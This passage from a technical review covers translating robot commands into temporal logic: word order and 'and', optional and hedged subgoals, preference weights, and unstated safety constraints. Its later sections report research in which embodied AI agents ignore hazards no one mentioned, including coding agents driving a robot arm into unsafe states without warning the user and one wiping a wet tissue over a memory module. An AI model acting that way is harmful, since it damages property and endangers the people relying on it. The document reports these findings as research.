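Paul Grice disagreed, observing that "I took out my key. I opened the door" suggests the same order without containing "and", so the order cannot come from the word. He explained it by a maxim of conversation, "Be orderly", under which speakers should recount events in the order they happened. Listeners assume that the speaker is following the maxim and infer the order. Grice called such an inference an implicature, something that a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. Bianchi (2013), in *Implicating*, connects this to Grice's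 broader principle that theorists should not give a word extra senses when general rules of conversation can explain how people understand it.

Jonathan Cohen found a difficulty with Grice's view that the order suggested by "and" is only an implicature, and Wilson and Sperber consider it serious. A guest complains that parties always go wrong in one of two ways: "I get drunk and no-one will talk to me", or the same two clauses joined by "and" in the opposite order. If order were only an implicature, both halves of the complaint would say the same thing, and they plainly don't. Wilson and Sperber conclude that Grice was right that listeners infer the order, but wrong to exclude it from what the speaker says. In their view, the inferred order is part of the statement's truth conditions.

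Others attribute more of the meaning to the word "and" itself. *The pragmatics of sentential coordination with and* (Blakemore and Carston, 2005) discusses an argument by Bar-Lev and Palacas that compares "Max fell asleep; he was tired" with "Max fell asleep and he was tired". The second clause can explain the first only in the version without "and", so the word seems to contribute something beyond ∧. Blakemore and Carston defend a minimal meaning for "and", though they no longer assume that it is exactly the logical one.

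All sides accept that context can remove the suggestion of order. Blakemore and Carston cite a woman who "did her BA in London and she did her A-levels in Leeds". British listeners know that A-levels come before university, so they easily reverse the order. Wilson and Sperber add the example of a speaker who signed a contract and had tea with an old friend on the same day, from which listeners infer no order. In another of their examples, a football match where "the home crowd cheered and the away crowd booed", the events overlap. They count four possibilities: the first event came earlier, the second came earlier, the two coincided, or the speaker conveys no particular order. The first, second and fourth correspond to the three partial orders for two goals. The third corresponds to F(a ∧ b), which the partial orders leave out.

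These are linguists' judgements about invented sentences, most of which are reports. Grice's maxim is about recounting events, whereas a command concerns events that haven't happened, so order of mention may not carry the same weight in commands. Wilson and Sperber's account is easier to apply to commands, because it relies on what listeners know about keys, doors and dropped glasses. It predicts a strong sense of order in "pick up the red box and place it in storage", where the first action makes the second possible, and a weak one in "check the kitchen and the lab".

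Translators follow both conventions. Liu and colleagues pair a command to go to a Thai restaurant "and" a Vietnamese one with the plain visit pattern. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) translates "Go to the red room and push the box into the green room" as F(red_room ∧ F green_room), a sequenced visit. Both translations are defensible if the box is in the red room, so a rule that always translates "and" the same way would get one of these commands wrong. The second translation also omits the box, so a robot can satisfy it by visiting the two rooms in order without pushing anything.

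Cohen's objection has a practical counterpart in conditional commands. Without an order, "If the alarm sounds and the door opens, call security" translates to (F alarm ∧ F door) → F call. With the alarm first, it becomes F(alarm ∧ F door) → F call. Adding order to a goal restricts the robot further, but adding it to a condition restricts the robot less. A translator that adds order here as a precaution would let the robot ignore a door that opens before the alarm sounds.

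### "Before", "while", "on the way" and lists

A command with "before" states the order of two tasks explicitly but can mention the later one first, as in "Before you check the lab, check the kitchen." According to *Processing of Sentences Containing Temporal Connectives*, people find such sentences harder because they build up the events as they read and have to revise when the earlier event is mentioned second. *Time after time* cites a corpus study in which adults more often used "before" and "after" with the events in chronological order. Ordinary training text would therefore contain fewer reversed sentences, and a language model might swap the two propositions when translating one, although neither study tested language models.

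"Before" also leaves open whether the second event has to happen. "Check the kitchen before you enter the lab" could be a request to visit both rooms, (¬b U a) ∧ F b, or to check the kitchen and stay out of the lab until then, ¬b U a. It could also be a standing rule that requires neither visit, ¬b W a. The weak until, W, is like U except that its right-hand side may never come true, so a robot that stays in the corridor forever satisfies the rule. The pattern libraries define "past avoidance" differently. Menghi and colleagues write it with U, so the robot must eventually meet the condition, and Liu and colleagues write it with W.

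"While" can refer to a single moment or a whole period. "Check the lab while carrying the sample" could mean F(b ∧ carrying), which the robot satisfies if it holds the sample for at least one step in the lab. It could also mean that the robot must hold the sample for the entire check. A disputed dataset label for "while delivering" is discussed later, with the statistical guarantees.

When a command includes deadlines, "then" also leaves unclear when the later time limit starts. In Fushimi and colleagues' command to reach B within 10 seconds "and then reach C within 15 seconds", the 15 seconds could start when the robot reaches B or at the beginning of the task. A robot that reaches B at second 8 and C at second 20 meets the deadline for C only if the 15 seconds start at B.

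"Check the kitchen on the way to the lab" puts the kitchen before the lab, so it can be translated as an ordered visit. The phrase also suggests that the detour to the kitchen should be short. LTL has no operator for the length of a detour, so the planner has to penalize long detours separately.

The wording around a plain list of goals is usually a better guide to their order than the commas are. One of Liu and colleagues' commands for a robot dog names five pieces of furniture to visit "in any order", another lists three places to visit "in that exact order" and forbids revisits, and others link every item with "then". These short phrases make clear whether the order matters. Numbering a list probably suggests a sequence more strongly than commas do, but it doesn't always require one, since the items on a numbered shopping list can be bought in any order.

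### The cost of too much order and of too little

Suppose the robot is one minute from the lab. The shortest route to the kitchen goes through the lab and takes another four minutes from there. A second corridor to the kitchen avoids the lab but takes seven minutes from the start.

| Formula | Fastest plan | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | through the lab to the kitchen | 5 minutes |
| Sequenced visit, kitchen then lab | through the lab to the kitchen, then back | 9 minutes |
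| Ordered or strict ordered visit | second corridor to the kitchen, then the lab | 11 minutes |

An ordered formula more than doubles the time needed to check both rooms. With a ten-minute deadline, it has no solution, and if someone blocks the second corridor, it has no solution under any deadline. If the speaker didn't care about the order, the translator created all of these problems by adding one.

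Dropping an intended order can do more harm. "Switch off the power and open the cabinet" becomes F off ∧ F open under the visit pattern, and the planner may have the robot open the cabinet first if it is closer. The sequenced formula F(off ∧ F open) still allows this, because the robot can open the cabinet while the power is on, switch off the power, and open the cabinet again (the BAB trace). The ordered formula (¬open U off) ∧ F open rules this out, but it does not stop someone from switching the power back on before the robot reaches the cabinet.

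The two mistakes also differ in how easily people notice them. If an order makes the task impossible, the planner can't find a plan, and a good planner reports this. Liu and colleagues' robot correctly aborted on 12 commands that it could not satisfy. A missing order produces a valid plan, which the robot carries out without any sign of a problem. Unnecessary delay falls in between, since a user may not know that a five-minute route existed.

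A reasonable default is to leave the order open unless the first action enables the second or makes it safe. If the first action enables the second, adding an ordering constraint usually does little harm, because the actions have to happen in that order anyway. Nobody can store a box before picking it up, for example. If the first action makes the second safe, the constraint is worth the delay it causes. If neither applies, as with the kitchen and the lab, order of mention is weak evidence about what the speaker wants, and a later section shows how to weigh it with a Bayesian calculation.

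The strictest formula is not always safe either. A robot that follows the strict kitchen-first formula satisfies a speaker who wanted that order or had no preference, but it fails one who wanted the lab first, unless it can check both rooms at the same moment.

### Ordering errors of current translators

Recent studies of translation errors do not treat missing order as a separate category. Newcomb and Ochoa sorted the faults in their models' incorrect formulas into nine types, and a formula could have several. The most common fault, with 32 cases, was omitting part of the requirement. In 23 cases the formula can be true on a run that violates the requirement, and in 18 it lacks an expected temporal operator. A missing order could fall under any of these three types, so the counts do not give its rate.

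*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) comes closer. It rejects formulas that are malformed, unsatisfiable or trivial, but 71.6% of its wrong formulas passed this filter. Of 100 of those analysed manually, 28% confused U, W and release (R), an operator that keeps one condition in force until another comes true. These operators express "before" and "until", so many of the confusions probably affect order, though some may only affect whether an event has to happen. The filter accepts any of the four visit formulas for any command, because all four are satisfiable and none is trivial.

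Order is also hard to recover when the sentence only implies it. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) gave 112 requirements from two aerospace systems to GPT-4o, a model now well behind the frontier, and got 49 correct formulas. One incorrect formula required an output at the same step as a mode change, although the requirement did not demand an immediate response. The paper attributes such errors to timing cues that are implicit or far from the words they govern. The older study by Liu and colleagues had a category for formulas of the right type with the propositions in the wrong places, which would include a "before" with its two events swapped, but their fine-tuned models more often produced a formula that matched no known pattern.

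Measuring order separately would take little work. For a two-goal command, a tester could run each translation on the four traces in the table above. If the speaker intended no order, a formula that rejects BA adds an order constraint. If the speaker wanted the kitchen strictly first, a formula that accepts BAB is too weak. Most benchmarks compare whole formulas for equivalence, which marks both formulas as wrong without distinguishing the two errors.

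Agreeing on the correct specification is harder. Two of the researchers who wrote Menghi and colleagues' pattern catalogue independently assigned its patterns to 436 existing robot requirements. They set aside 66 that the patterns could not express and 102 that at least one of them found ambiguous. They chose different patterns for 156 (58%) of the 268 requirements that both considered clear. Some of the differing choices may have been equivalent, and many concerned triggers or avoidance instead of order.

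## Optional and hedged subgoals

Take the command "Bring the report and, if you can, a coffee." Let report be true when the robot hands over the report, and coffee when it hands over a coffee. The first half of the command translates to F report. The second half is harder to translate because the speaker wants the coffee but will accept a run without it.

Encoding an optional coffee delivery as F coffee ∨ ¬F coffee adds no constraint, because every trace satisfies that formula. Conjoining it with F report gives a formula equivalent to F report, so a planner that minimises travel time will never fetch the coffee.

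No LTL formula can express the speaker's preference for coffee. The speaker ranks runs in three grades: both items, the report alone, and no report. An LTL formula can only be satisfied or violated. If it accepts runs with only the report, those runs count the same as runs with both items. If it rejects them, the coffee becomes compulsory. The preference therefore has to be recorded outside the formula.

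Translating "as soon as possible" runs into the same limitation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* describes a mistranslated requirement to start a heading adjustment "as soon as possible", and attributes the error to the missing time limit. A time limit would give the translator a condition to formalize, but the phrase means that the earlier the adjustment starts, the better the run.

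### Four ways to encode the coffee

Suppose that delivering the report takes 6 minutes and the coffee adds 4.

| Encoding | What the planner receives | Coffee machine works | Coffee machine is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | F report ∧ F coffee | both, 10 minutes | no plan, so no report |
| Omitted | F report | report only, 6 minutes | report only |
| Required when feasible | F report ∧ F coffee if that has a plan, otherwise F report | both, 10 minutes | report only |
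| Soft | F report, with a cost or a rank for missing the coffee | depends on the cost or rank | report only |

The compulsory encoding fails badly when the coffee machine is broken, because the speaker doesn't get the report either. Even someone who says "Bring the report and a coffee", without hedging, would presumably still want the report.

The feasible encoding is a procedure that tries one formula and then another. A single formula can approximate it if the robot has a proposition for the state of the machine, as in F report ∧ (machine_on → F coffee). But machine_on refers to the first step, so if somebody switches the machine on a minute later, the formula does not require coffee. F machine_on → F coffee covers the later moment, but a robot that has to switch the machine on itself can satisfy this formula by leaving it off.

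### Weights

The simplest soft encoding adds a penalty of w minutes if the robot arrives without coffee. Bringing only the report then totals 6 + w minutes and bringing both items totals 10, so the robot fetches the coffee if w is greater than 4, and the plans tie if w is exactly 4. The weight w therefore sets the limit on how long a detour the robot will make for the coffee.

Gerevini and Long (2005), in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, added such penalties to PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which researchers use to describe problems to automated planners. A user can mark a condition as a preference. Within the goal, a preference counts as true on every run, just like F coffee ∨ ¬F coffee. The condition affects only the plan metric, the quantity that the planner minimises. It does so through the term is-violated, which equals 1 if the plan misses the coffee and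 0 otherwise. With the metric total-time + 5 × is-violated, a plan for the report alone scores 11 and a plan for both items scores 10.

In one of their examples, someone has three jobs to finish and would also like to take a coffee break, ideally a sociable one, finish reviewing a paper, and get home at a reasonable time. The metric adds 5 points per hour, 4 for missing the sociable break, 2 more for taking no break at all, and 1 for not finishing the review. A 4-hour plan without extras scores 27, a 6-hour plan with the review and a solitary break scores 34, and an 8-hour plan with everything scores 40. The planner minimizes the score, so it skips the extras. At 1 point per hour, the scores would be 11, 10 and 8, which reverses the order. The English description ranks getting home above a sociable break, but it doesn't specify a weight for each hour.

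The specification also has to define what counts as one preference. If five people would like coffee and the robot can carry only four cups, a single preference for "everyone has coffee" fails whether the robot brings four cups or none, so it gives the robot no reason to bring any. Five separate preferences give it a reason to bring four. In PDDL3, placing "for all" inside the preference creates a single preference, while placing it outside creates one for each person.

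A weight does not always make a goal optional. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (2025) uses a weighted version of STL in which the robustness of a conjunction is min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the robustness of its two halves and both weights are positive. If the report half has a robustness of 2 and a weight of 1, and the coffee half has a robustness of −1 and a weight of 0.1, the result is min(2, −0.1) = −0.1. The weights change only how the margins compare, so the run still violates the formula and the coffee is still compulsory.

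### Priorities

A priority ordering compares plans on the most important item and uses the next only to break a tie. *An Extended Query Language for Action Languages* gives the example of a traveller who would like to pick up a coffee on the way to the airport but considers getting there more important. Ranking the coffee lower is easy, but deciding where time belongs in the ordering is harder.

| Rule | Coffee adds 0 minutes | Coffee adds 4 minutes | Coffee adds 40 minutes |
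|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 3 minutes | fetch | skip | skip |
| Weight of 5 minutes | fetch | fetch | skip |
| Report, then coffee, then time | fetch | fetch | fetch |
| Report, then time, then coffee | fetch | skip | skip |

If the specification ranks coffee above time, the robot accepts any delay to get the coffee, as it does under the feasible encoding. If time ranks higher, the robot skips the coffee when getting it would add even one second. Only a weight can specify that the coffee is worth a 4-minute delay but not a 40-minute one.

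A large enough weight can have the same effect as a priority, but Gerevini and Long point out that it must exceed every possible saving in time, and the user may not know how large that is. They suggest minimizing is-violated + (1 − 1/total-time) instead. The second term approaches 1 as plans get longer but never reaches it, so it should never outweigh a violation. This works if time is measured in minutes. The report alone takes 6 minutes and scores 1 + 5/6, about 1.83, while both items take 10 minutes and score 0.9, so the robot fetches the coffee. If time is measured in hours, the same plans score −8 and −5, so the robot skips the coffee. The metric enforces the priority only if every plan takes at least one unit of time, a condition that Gerevini and Long do not mention.

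Weights and priorities also differ when there are several optional items. Suppose the speaker would also like the newspaper and the post, and the robot can carry the report with either the coffee or the other two items. *Planning with Qualitative Temporal Preferences* (Bienvenu, Fritz and McIlraith, 2006) defines a language that covers both weights and priorities. Its basic statements are LTL-style conditions on a plan, which score 0 if satisfied and 1 if not. If the scores are added, the coffee plan gets 2 because it misses two items, and the newspaper and post plan gets 1, so the robot leaves the coffee. Under the paper's lexicographic rule, with coffee listed first, the robot brings the coffee.

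The language also allows graded substitutes. For example, a speaker can give coffee the value 0 and tea 0.4, and a plan with neither scores 1. A conditional preference, such as "if the machine is on, then coffee", counts as fully satisfied when the condition is false. As in the LTL version above, a condition without a temporal operator refers to the start of the plan, so the robot has no reason to act if the machine comes on later.

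*Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro et al., 2013) gives every LTL formula a reward and looks for the run with the highest total. The motivation is strict priorities, such as when a car may leave its lane to pass a parked vehicle but avoiding a collision is more important. Adding up rewards does not guarantee such an order. If the report is worth 10 and the coffee, newspaper and post are worth 5, 3 and 3, a robot that has to choose between the report and the three extras will leave the report behind, because the extras total 11. The report needs a reward above 11 to take priority over all three. The total does not include travel time, so a coffee with a reward of 1 justifies a detour of any length.

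Tůmová and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that ranks the formulas and satisfies as many as possible from the top down, without skipping any. If the ranking were report, coffee, newspaper and the coffee machine were broken, the earlier method would satisfy only the report, and the robot would have no reason to bring a newspaper that lay on its route. Someone who says "a coffee if you can, and a newspaper if you can" probably still wants the newspaper when there is no coffee.

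Other formalisms mix the two ideas. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes safety specifications that sort rules into priority levels and also give each rule a weight. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents rulebooks, developed for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the rules have a priority order that need not rank every pair. A rulebook could place the report at the top, with delay and missing coffee below it and unranked against each other. Neither the 6-minute plan nor the 10-minute plan would then be better. This represents the command faithfully, because the speaker never said what the coffee was worth, but it leaves the choice between the plans to something outside the rulebook.

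People can supply the missing priority order by comparing example outcomes. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, starts with a rulebook and a set of outcomes that people have compared. Its algorithm tries swapping the priorities of two groups of rules, keeps the swap that most improves agreement with the human judgments, and repeats until no swap helps. The adjusted rulebooks matched human judgments significantly better than the initial one, so priorities that seem sensible may still need correction.

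### What counts as "can"

So far the robot has known in advance whether it can get a coffee. Often that depends on others, such as a colleague who has to unlock the kitchen. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) distinguishes several senses of "can", and some of the stronger ones require the agent to be able to secure the outcome itself. In those senses, the robot doesn't have to get the coffee if the kitchen is locked. But a speaker who says "if you can" probably expects it to at least check the door.

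*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) gives algorithms for both interpretations in LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. Max-guarantee synthesis commits in advance to a maximal set of objectives that the system can guarantee, so it would drop the coffee objective if the kitchen might stay locked. Max-observation synthesis maximises the objectives that the system achieves in each run, which can vary, and so gives the robot a reason to try the door.

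A best-effort strategy is another way to formalise trying. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) defines it as one that does not needlessly prevent the goal. Such a strategy always exists, and it guarantees the goal whenever that is possible. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) notes that it also adapts during the run. If a colleague opens the kitchen and getting the coffee can then be guaranteed, the strategy will get it.

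"Good-enough" synthesis sounds similar to best-effort synthesis but can be stricter. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) gives the example of a machine that should make coffee at every press of a button, which it can't guarantee because users may refuse to refill the water. A good-enough machine has to succeed only for sequences of user actions under which some response would succeed. Suppose that there are two coffee machines on different floors, one of them is broken, and the robot has time to try only one. Whichever machine is broken, trying the other would have produced coffee, so a good-enough robot must succeed in both cases, which it can't do without knowing which machine works. A best-effort robot must try one of the machines, but it can be either.

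None of these definitions limits effort. If the office machine is broken and there is a café across town, a coffee is still possible, and a robot that takes "if possible" literally will go there, though most people would not. The command gives no numerical limit on effort, just as "come back soon" gives no deadline. For a single optional item, a cutoff of 5 extra minutes works like a weight of 5, apart from ties. If two items each add 4 minutes, a robot that gives each a weight of 5 will fetch both and take 8 extra minutes, but a total cutoff of 5 minutes allows only one.

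### Politeness, permission and "try to"

"Could you maybe bring a coffee?" usually means the speaker wants a coffee. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) treats "Could you turn the music down?" as a softened form of "Turn the music down", with weaker force but the same content. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists "if you could just..." as an example of polite phrasing. When the hedge is only politeness, the right formula is F coffee, with a fallback if the machine is broken.

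A distinguishing trace can separate polite hedges from hedges that make a subgoal optional. In one such trace, the coffee machine works, the detour takes 4 minutes, nothing else is urgent, and the robot arrives with only the report. A speaker who hedged only to be polite will ask where the coffee is. The position of the hedge is also evidence. In "Could you maybe bring the report and a coffee?", the hedge covers both items, and treating both as optional would leave the robot with nothing it has to do. In "Bring the report and, if you can, a coffee", the report has no hedge, so the hedge on the coffee is more likely to be meant literally.

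"You may bring a coffee" can give permission rather than make a request. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) gives the standard definition from the logic of obligation, in which an action is optional if it is neither obligatory nor forbidden. The formula F coffee ∨ ¬F coffee is correct for this kind of permission, because the speaker is asking for nothing.

Permissions matter when they lift a ban. If the robot already has the rule G ¬kitchen and the speaker says "You may go into the kitchen for a coffee", the translator has to rewrite the old rule, because adding a formula with ∧ cannot allow a run that the rule forbids. *SafeAuto* (2025) prompts its model to ignore conditional permissions worded with "may" when it turns driving rules into logic. This loses nothing if the permission stands alone, but if it is an exception to a ban, the car keeps the full ban. A phrase with "may only"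 has to be translated because it imposes a ban. In a requirement from Newcomb and Ochoa, one user "may talk" while the others "may only listen", which forbids the others to talk.

"Try to avoid the wet floor" hedges a safety rule. If the rule becomes a hard constraint, G ¬wet, the robot has no plan when the only route is wet. If it becomes a soft constraint with a weight, the robot can trade safety for time. With a weight of 2, it would choose a 5-minute wet route over an 8-minute dry one, because 5 + 2 is less than 8. The speaker more likely means that the robot should cross the wet floor only if it has no other way, which ranks the rule below making the delivery and above saving time. On this reading, "try" allows that avoiding the floor may be impossible but doesn't make it less important.

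The rule should also still apply after the robot breaks it. PDDL3 records only whether a plan violates a preference, so once the robot has touched the wet floor, staying there adds no further penalty. Gerevini and Long suggest measuring how long the violation lasts as a future extension, and a rule in a rulebook can do this by counting the seconds the robot spends on the wet floor.

*Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) describes how to synthesize a controller that satisfies a hard LTL formula and, subject to that, satisfies a set of soft formulas as well as possible. The soft formulas must be safety properties, meaning that any violation can be detected after finitely many steps. G ¬wet is a safety property, but F coffee is not unless it is given a deadline, because the robot could always still bring the coffee later. *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability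 of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) allows any soft LTL formula if the user supplies weaker versions of it in order of strength. For example, G ¬wet can be weakened to F G ¬wet, which lets the robot cross the wet area but requires it to eventually leave for good.

### How language models handle hedges

There is little direct evidence on whether language models translate hedges correctly. The closest studies examine how models judge or obey differently worded rules, and they suggest that the answer depends on the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the verb in a rule from "must" through "should" to "recommend". GPT-OSS, Qwen 3.5 and Llama 4 almost always complied with every version, while compliance by Grok and DeepSeek collapsed when the wording was weaker than an imperative. If these habits carry over to translation, which would need testing, the first three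 models would tend to make hedged subgoals compulsory and the other two would tend to drop them.

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) studied how "must", "ought to", "should" and "have to" affect models' judgments of what is obligatory. It left out "may", "can" and "would", the words that matter most for optional goals, because their link to obligation is weak or ambiguous.

Many translators could not express the coffee as optional even if the model recognized that it was. The prompt in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) allows only an LTL formula as output, and forbids domain assumptions and any proposition not already in the input. The model cannot assign a weight or a priority, or add machine_on, so it can only make the coffee compulsory or leave it out. Models also don't reliably report when a goal can't be expressed. *Which LLM is Best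 for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) told its models that some goals might not be expressible, and found that they still wrote PDDL goals for inexpressible ones.

An output language that can express preferences helps only if the prompt calls for them. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) has models write PDDL3, which includes preferences, but the prompt instructs them to make the files satisfy a stated constraint, so a model that follows it will write a hard constraint rather than a preference.

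Several recent systems have people make the distinction instead. In *From Language to Logic* (2026), operators state hard constraints and soft preferences separately. The hard constraints are translated into STL formulas, and the paper assumes this translation is correct. The soft preferences become costs on the robot's map, such as a higher cost for flying above pavements than above grass. *U-Define* (2026) also separates the two, using formal verification for hard constraints and a language model for soft ones. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) postpones the decision. A language model translates goals and preferences into LTLf, and the user looks at sample plans and selects which goals and preferences to enforce in the next round. A user could enforce the coffee subgoal, see that it adds 4 minutes, and decide whether it is worth the time.

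Automatic sorting by wording is less reliable. *LLM Routing as Reasoning* (2026), which concerns choosing between language models, turns precise requests into hard constraints and vague ones into soft constraints. This would often be wrong for robot commands, since "if you can, a coffee" is precise but optional, and "come back soon" is vague but compulsory. Training data may add to the confusion, because some research on instruction following defines the terms differently. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) and *LsrIF* (2026) call a constraint soft if a program cannot reliably check it, as with the tone of a text. By that definition, an optional coffee is a hard constraint, because a program can check whether it arrived.

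## Safety constraints the speaker does not state

Most commands, unlike "try to avoid the wet floor", do not mention hazards, because speakers omit what they take for granted. A planner accounts only for what is included in its formula, standing rules or map, so a correct translation of the command can still permit harm.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) explain in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a full account of a task covers what to do and a much larger set of things not to do. People forget the second part because their surroundings already satisfy it. For example, speakers do not think to mention a vase in the hall while it is intact. The paper compares this to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI that arises because a specification has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

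### The soup and the wet floor

A user tells a robot, "Take the soup to room 4." The proposition *carrying* is true when the robot holds the soup, *delivered* when it sets the soup down in room 4, and *wet* when the robot is on a wet floor. The shortest route takes two minutes and crosses a freshly mopped corridor, while a dry route takes three.

- Without the missing constraint: F delivered
- With it: F delivered ∧ G ¬wet

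Under the first formula, a planner that minimises travel time takes the mopped corridor. F delivered matches the words exactly, so the translation has no error, but most speakers would object to the run if they saw it.

Even a translator that notices the gap has to decide which constraint is missing.

| Added constraint | What it still permits |
|---|---|
| G ¬wet | no contact with the wet floor at any time |
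| ¬wet U delivered | driving back over the wet floor after the delivery |
| G(carrying → ¬wet) | crossing the wet floor whenever the robot isn't holding the soup |

The last version is enough if the concern is spilled soup, but preventing tracks on a clean floor requires the first. The first version has no solution if the robot is already on the wet floor, because G includes the present step. All three versions need a proposition for wet floors, which the robot's map may not have, and none requires the robot to keep the bowl level.

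Other unstated constraints concern order or time. *SafeMind* (2025) gives the examples of releasing a pressure cooker's pressure before opening it and turning off a stove within two steps. It rightly treats the time window as a separate type of constraint, because G(stove_on → F stove_off) is satisfied even if the stove is turned off hours later.

### Good defaults and deliberate omissions

Planners enforce some safety constraints by default. Robots avoid walls without a formula that requires it, and Quartey and colleagues' planner adds its own no-go zones. But these defaults cover only the hazards that their designers foresaw. A collision checker, for example, treats a wet floor as free space because there is no obstacle on it. Planners built on language models may do better, since they have probably learned that wet floors are slippery, but whether they use that knowledge is an empirical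 question.

The speaker may also have left the wet floor out of her command on purpose. Perhaps she mopped it herself and knows this robot has good tyres. In that case, F delivered is the right formula, and adding G ¬wet wastes a minute. If the dry route took fifteen minutes, the soup would arrive cold. Her words are the same whether she forgot the floor or decided it didn't matter. When the detour is short and the soup is hot, it is better to assume she forgot, but that judgement depends on the consequences of being wrong and doesn't apply to every hazard.

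### What agents do when nobody mentions the hazard

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks that the instructions leave out. It checks each safety condition at the moment it matters, so an agent that puts an apple on a dirty plate and then wipes the plate fails, although the final scene looks fine. The agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely, even with a general reminder to consider hazards.

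The models were much worse at taking precautions before a risky action than at making things safe afterwards. InternVL3-78B, one of the better open models, met 81.8% of the conditions that applied after a risky action, such as turning off the stove, but only 18.3% of those that had to be met beforehand, such as moving an oil bottle away from the burner. Some hazards also appear only during the task. For example, the agent discovers that a plate is dirty when it opens the cabinet, so no translator could have identified that hazard from the initial scene.

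*SPOC* (Kim, Jeon et al., 2026) compared the same tasks with the safety constraints stated and left out. Its 25 tasks cover fire, water, injury, damage and pollution, and a typical constraint is to close a tap within three steps of opening it. GPT-5 mini succeeded without a violation on 24% of the tasks when the prompt included the constraints and on none when it didn't. The best model, o4-mini, fell from 28% to 1.3%. Both models are now old and struggled with the tasks themselves, so stronger models may not show a drop of the same size.

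Newer models can fail in the same way. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) let GPT-6 models control a robot arm by writing code. When the scene made an otherwise harmless request dangerous, the agents reached an unsafe state 71% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. They never warned the user or asked for confirmation. In a single run on a real arm, GPT-6 Astra was asked to wipe an object and rubbed a visibly wet tissue over a bare memory module. Sun and Zhang chose their cases to be hazardous, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary commands go wrong, but the results do show that a capable model can proceed even when the hazard is visible to it.

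Most of this evidence comes from household simulators, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that tests of embodied agents remain concentrated there.

### Adding standing rules to every command

The most direct remedy is to add a fixed set of rules to each task formula. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) translates rules into LTL, combines them with ∧ and compiles the result into an automaton that monitors the agent and prunes unsafe actions. If the set includes G ¬wet, the speaker doesn't have to tell the agent to avoid the wet floor.

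*Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (2025) instead checks whether every run that the task formula allows also satisfies the rules. F delivered would fail, with the trip through the mopped corridor as a counterexample, and a language model would then revise the formula.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports 100% conformance to developers' rules on several benchmarks for software agents. This enforcement does not protect against hazards that no rule covers.

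A safety rule can also make a reasonable command impossible. Under the rule G ¬wet, "Mop up the spill in the corridor" becomes F mopped ∧ G ¬wet, which the robot cannot satisfy if it has to stand in the spill to mop it. Changing the rule to G(wet → mopping) would allow mopping, but someone has to foresee the exception. If the speaker says "go straight through, it's only water", the system has to rewrite the rule, as with the permissions in the previous section.

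Safety constraints can distort a task even when they leave it possible. In the demonstration in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, one of the ten constraints applied to the command "deliver the book to the bookshelf" forbids going to the bedside table before going to the bookshelf. If the book is on the bedside table, as it is in the sample plan in the prompt, the robot has to go to the bookshelf without the book first.

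Safety rules also have to be translated correctly. In *SENTINEL*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave language models safety rules for household tasks and compared the resulting LTL with reference formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 produced an equivalent formula 76.4% of the time and GPT-5.5 did so 71.4% of the time. These errors matter less than they would for commands, because a person can check a standing rule once and reuse it. A harder problem is that a rule prevents only the hazards that its propositions capture. Some plans in *SENTINEL* pass a symbolic check but turn out to be unsafe in simulation, for example because a phone ends up close enough to water to get wet or a lit candle stands too close to paper.

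*RoboSafe* (2025) checks actions during the task with executable, context-aware safety logic. Agents without a guardrail produced safe plans for long tasks only 10% of the time. Adding the logic more than tripled their performance, but with such a low baseline they could still fail often.

### Inferring constraints from the scene

Shah and colleagues treat the state of a room as evidence of what people want. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking around the room, so she probably took care not to break it.

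Their algorithm gives each state s the reward θ·f(s), where f(s) lists features such as the number of broken vases and θ holds their weights. It looks for the weights that best explain the present state s₀:

θ_Alice = argmax over θ of p(s₀ | θ)

The algorithm computes p(s₀ | θ) by adding up the probabilities of all the paths Alice could have taken to reach s₀ if she were pursuing the reward θ with some randomness. An intact vase is more likely if her reward penalises broken ones. The robot then maximises θ_Alice + λθ_spec, where θ_spec is the reward for the stated task and λ sets how much the task counts.

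In small grid worlds, Shah and colleagues' robot walked around a vase without being told to. They gave the robot hand-coded features and full knowledge of how each world works, a setup they call unrealistic.

They also constructed a case where the method fails. The vase stood far from any route Alice would have used, so the robot could infer nothing from the vase being intact and walked over it. When the robot was uncertain where Alice had started, it avoided this vase, because some of her possible routes passed it. Similarly, if somebody mopped the corridor two minutes ago, nobody has had a reason to walk around it yet, so the scene contains no trace of the preference.

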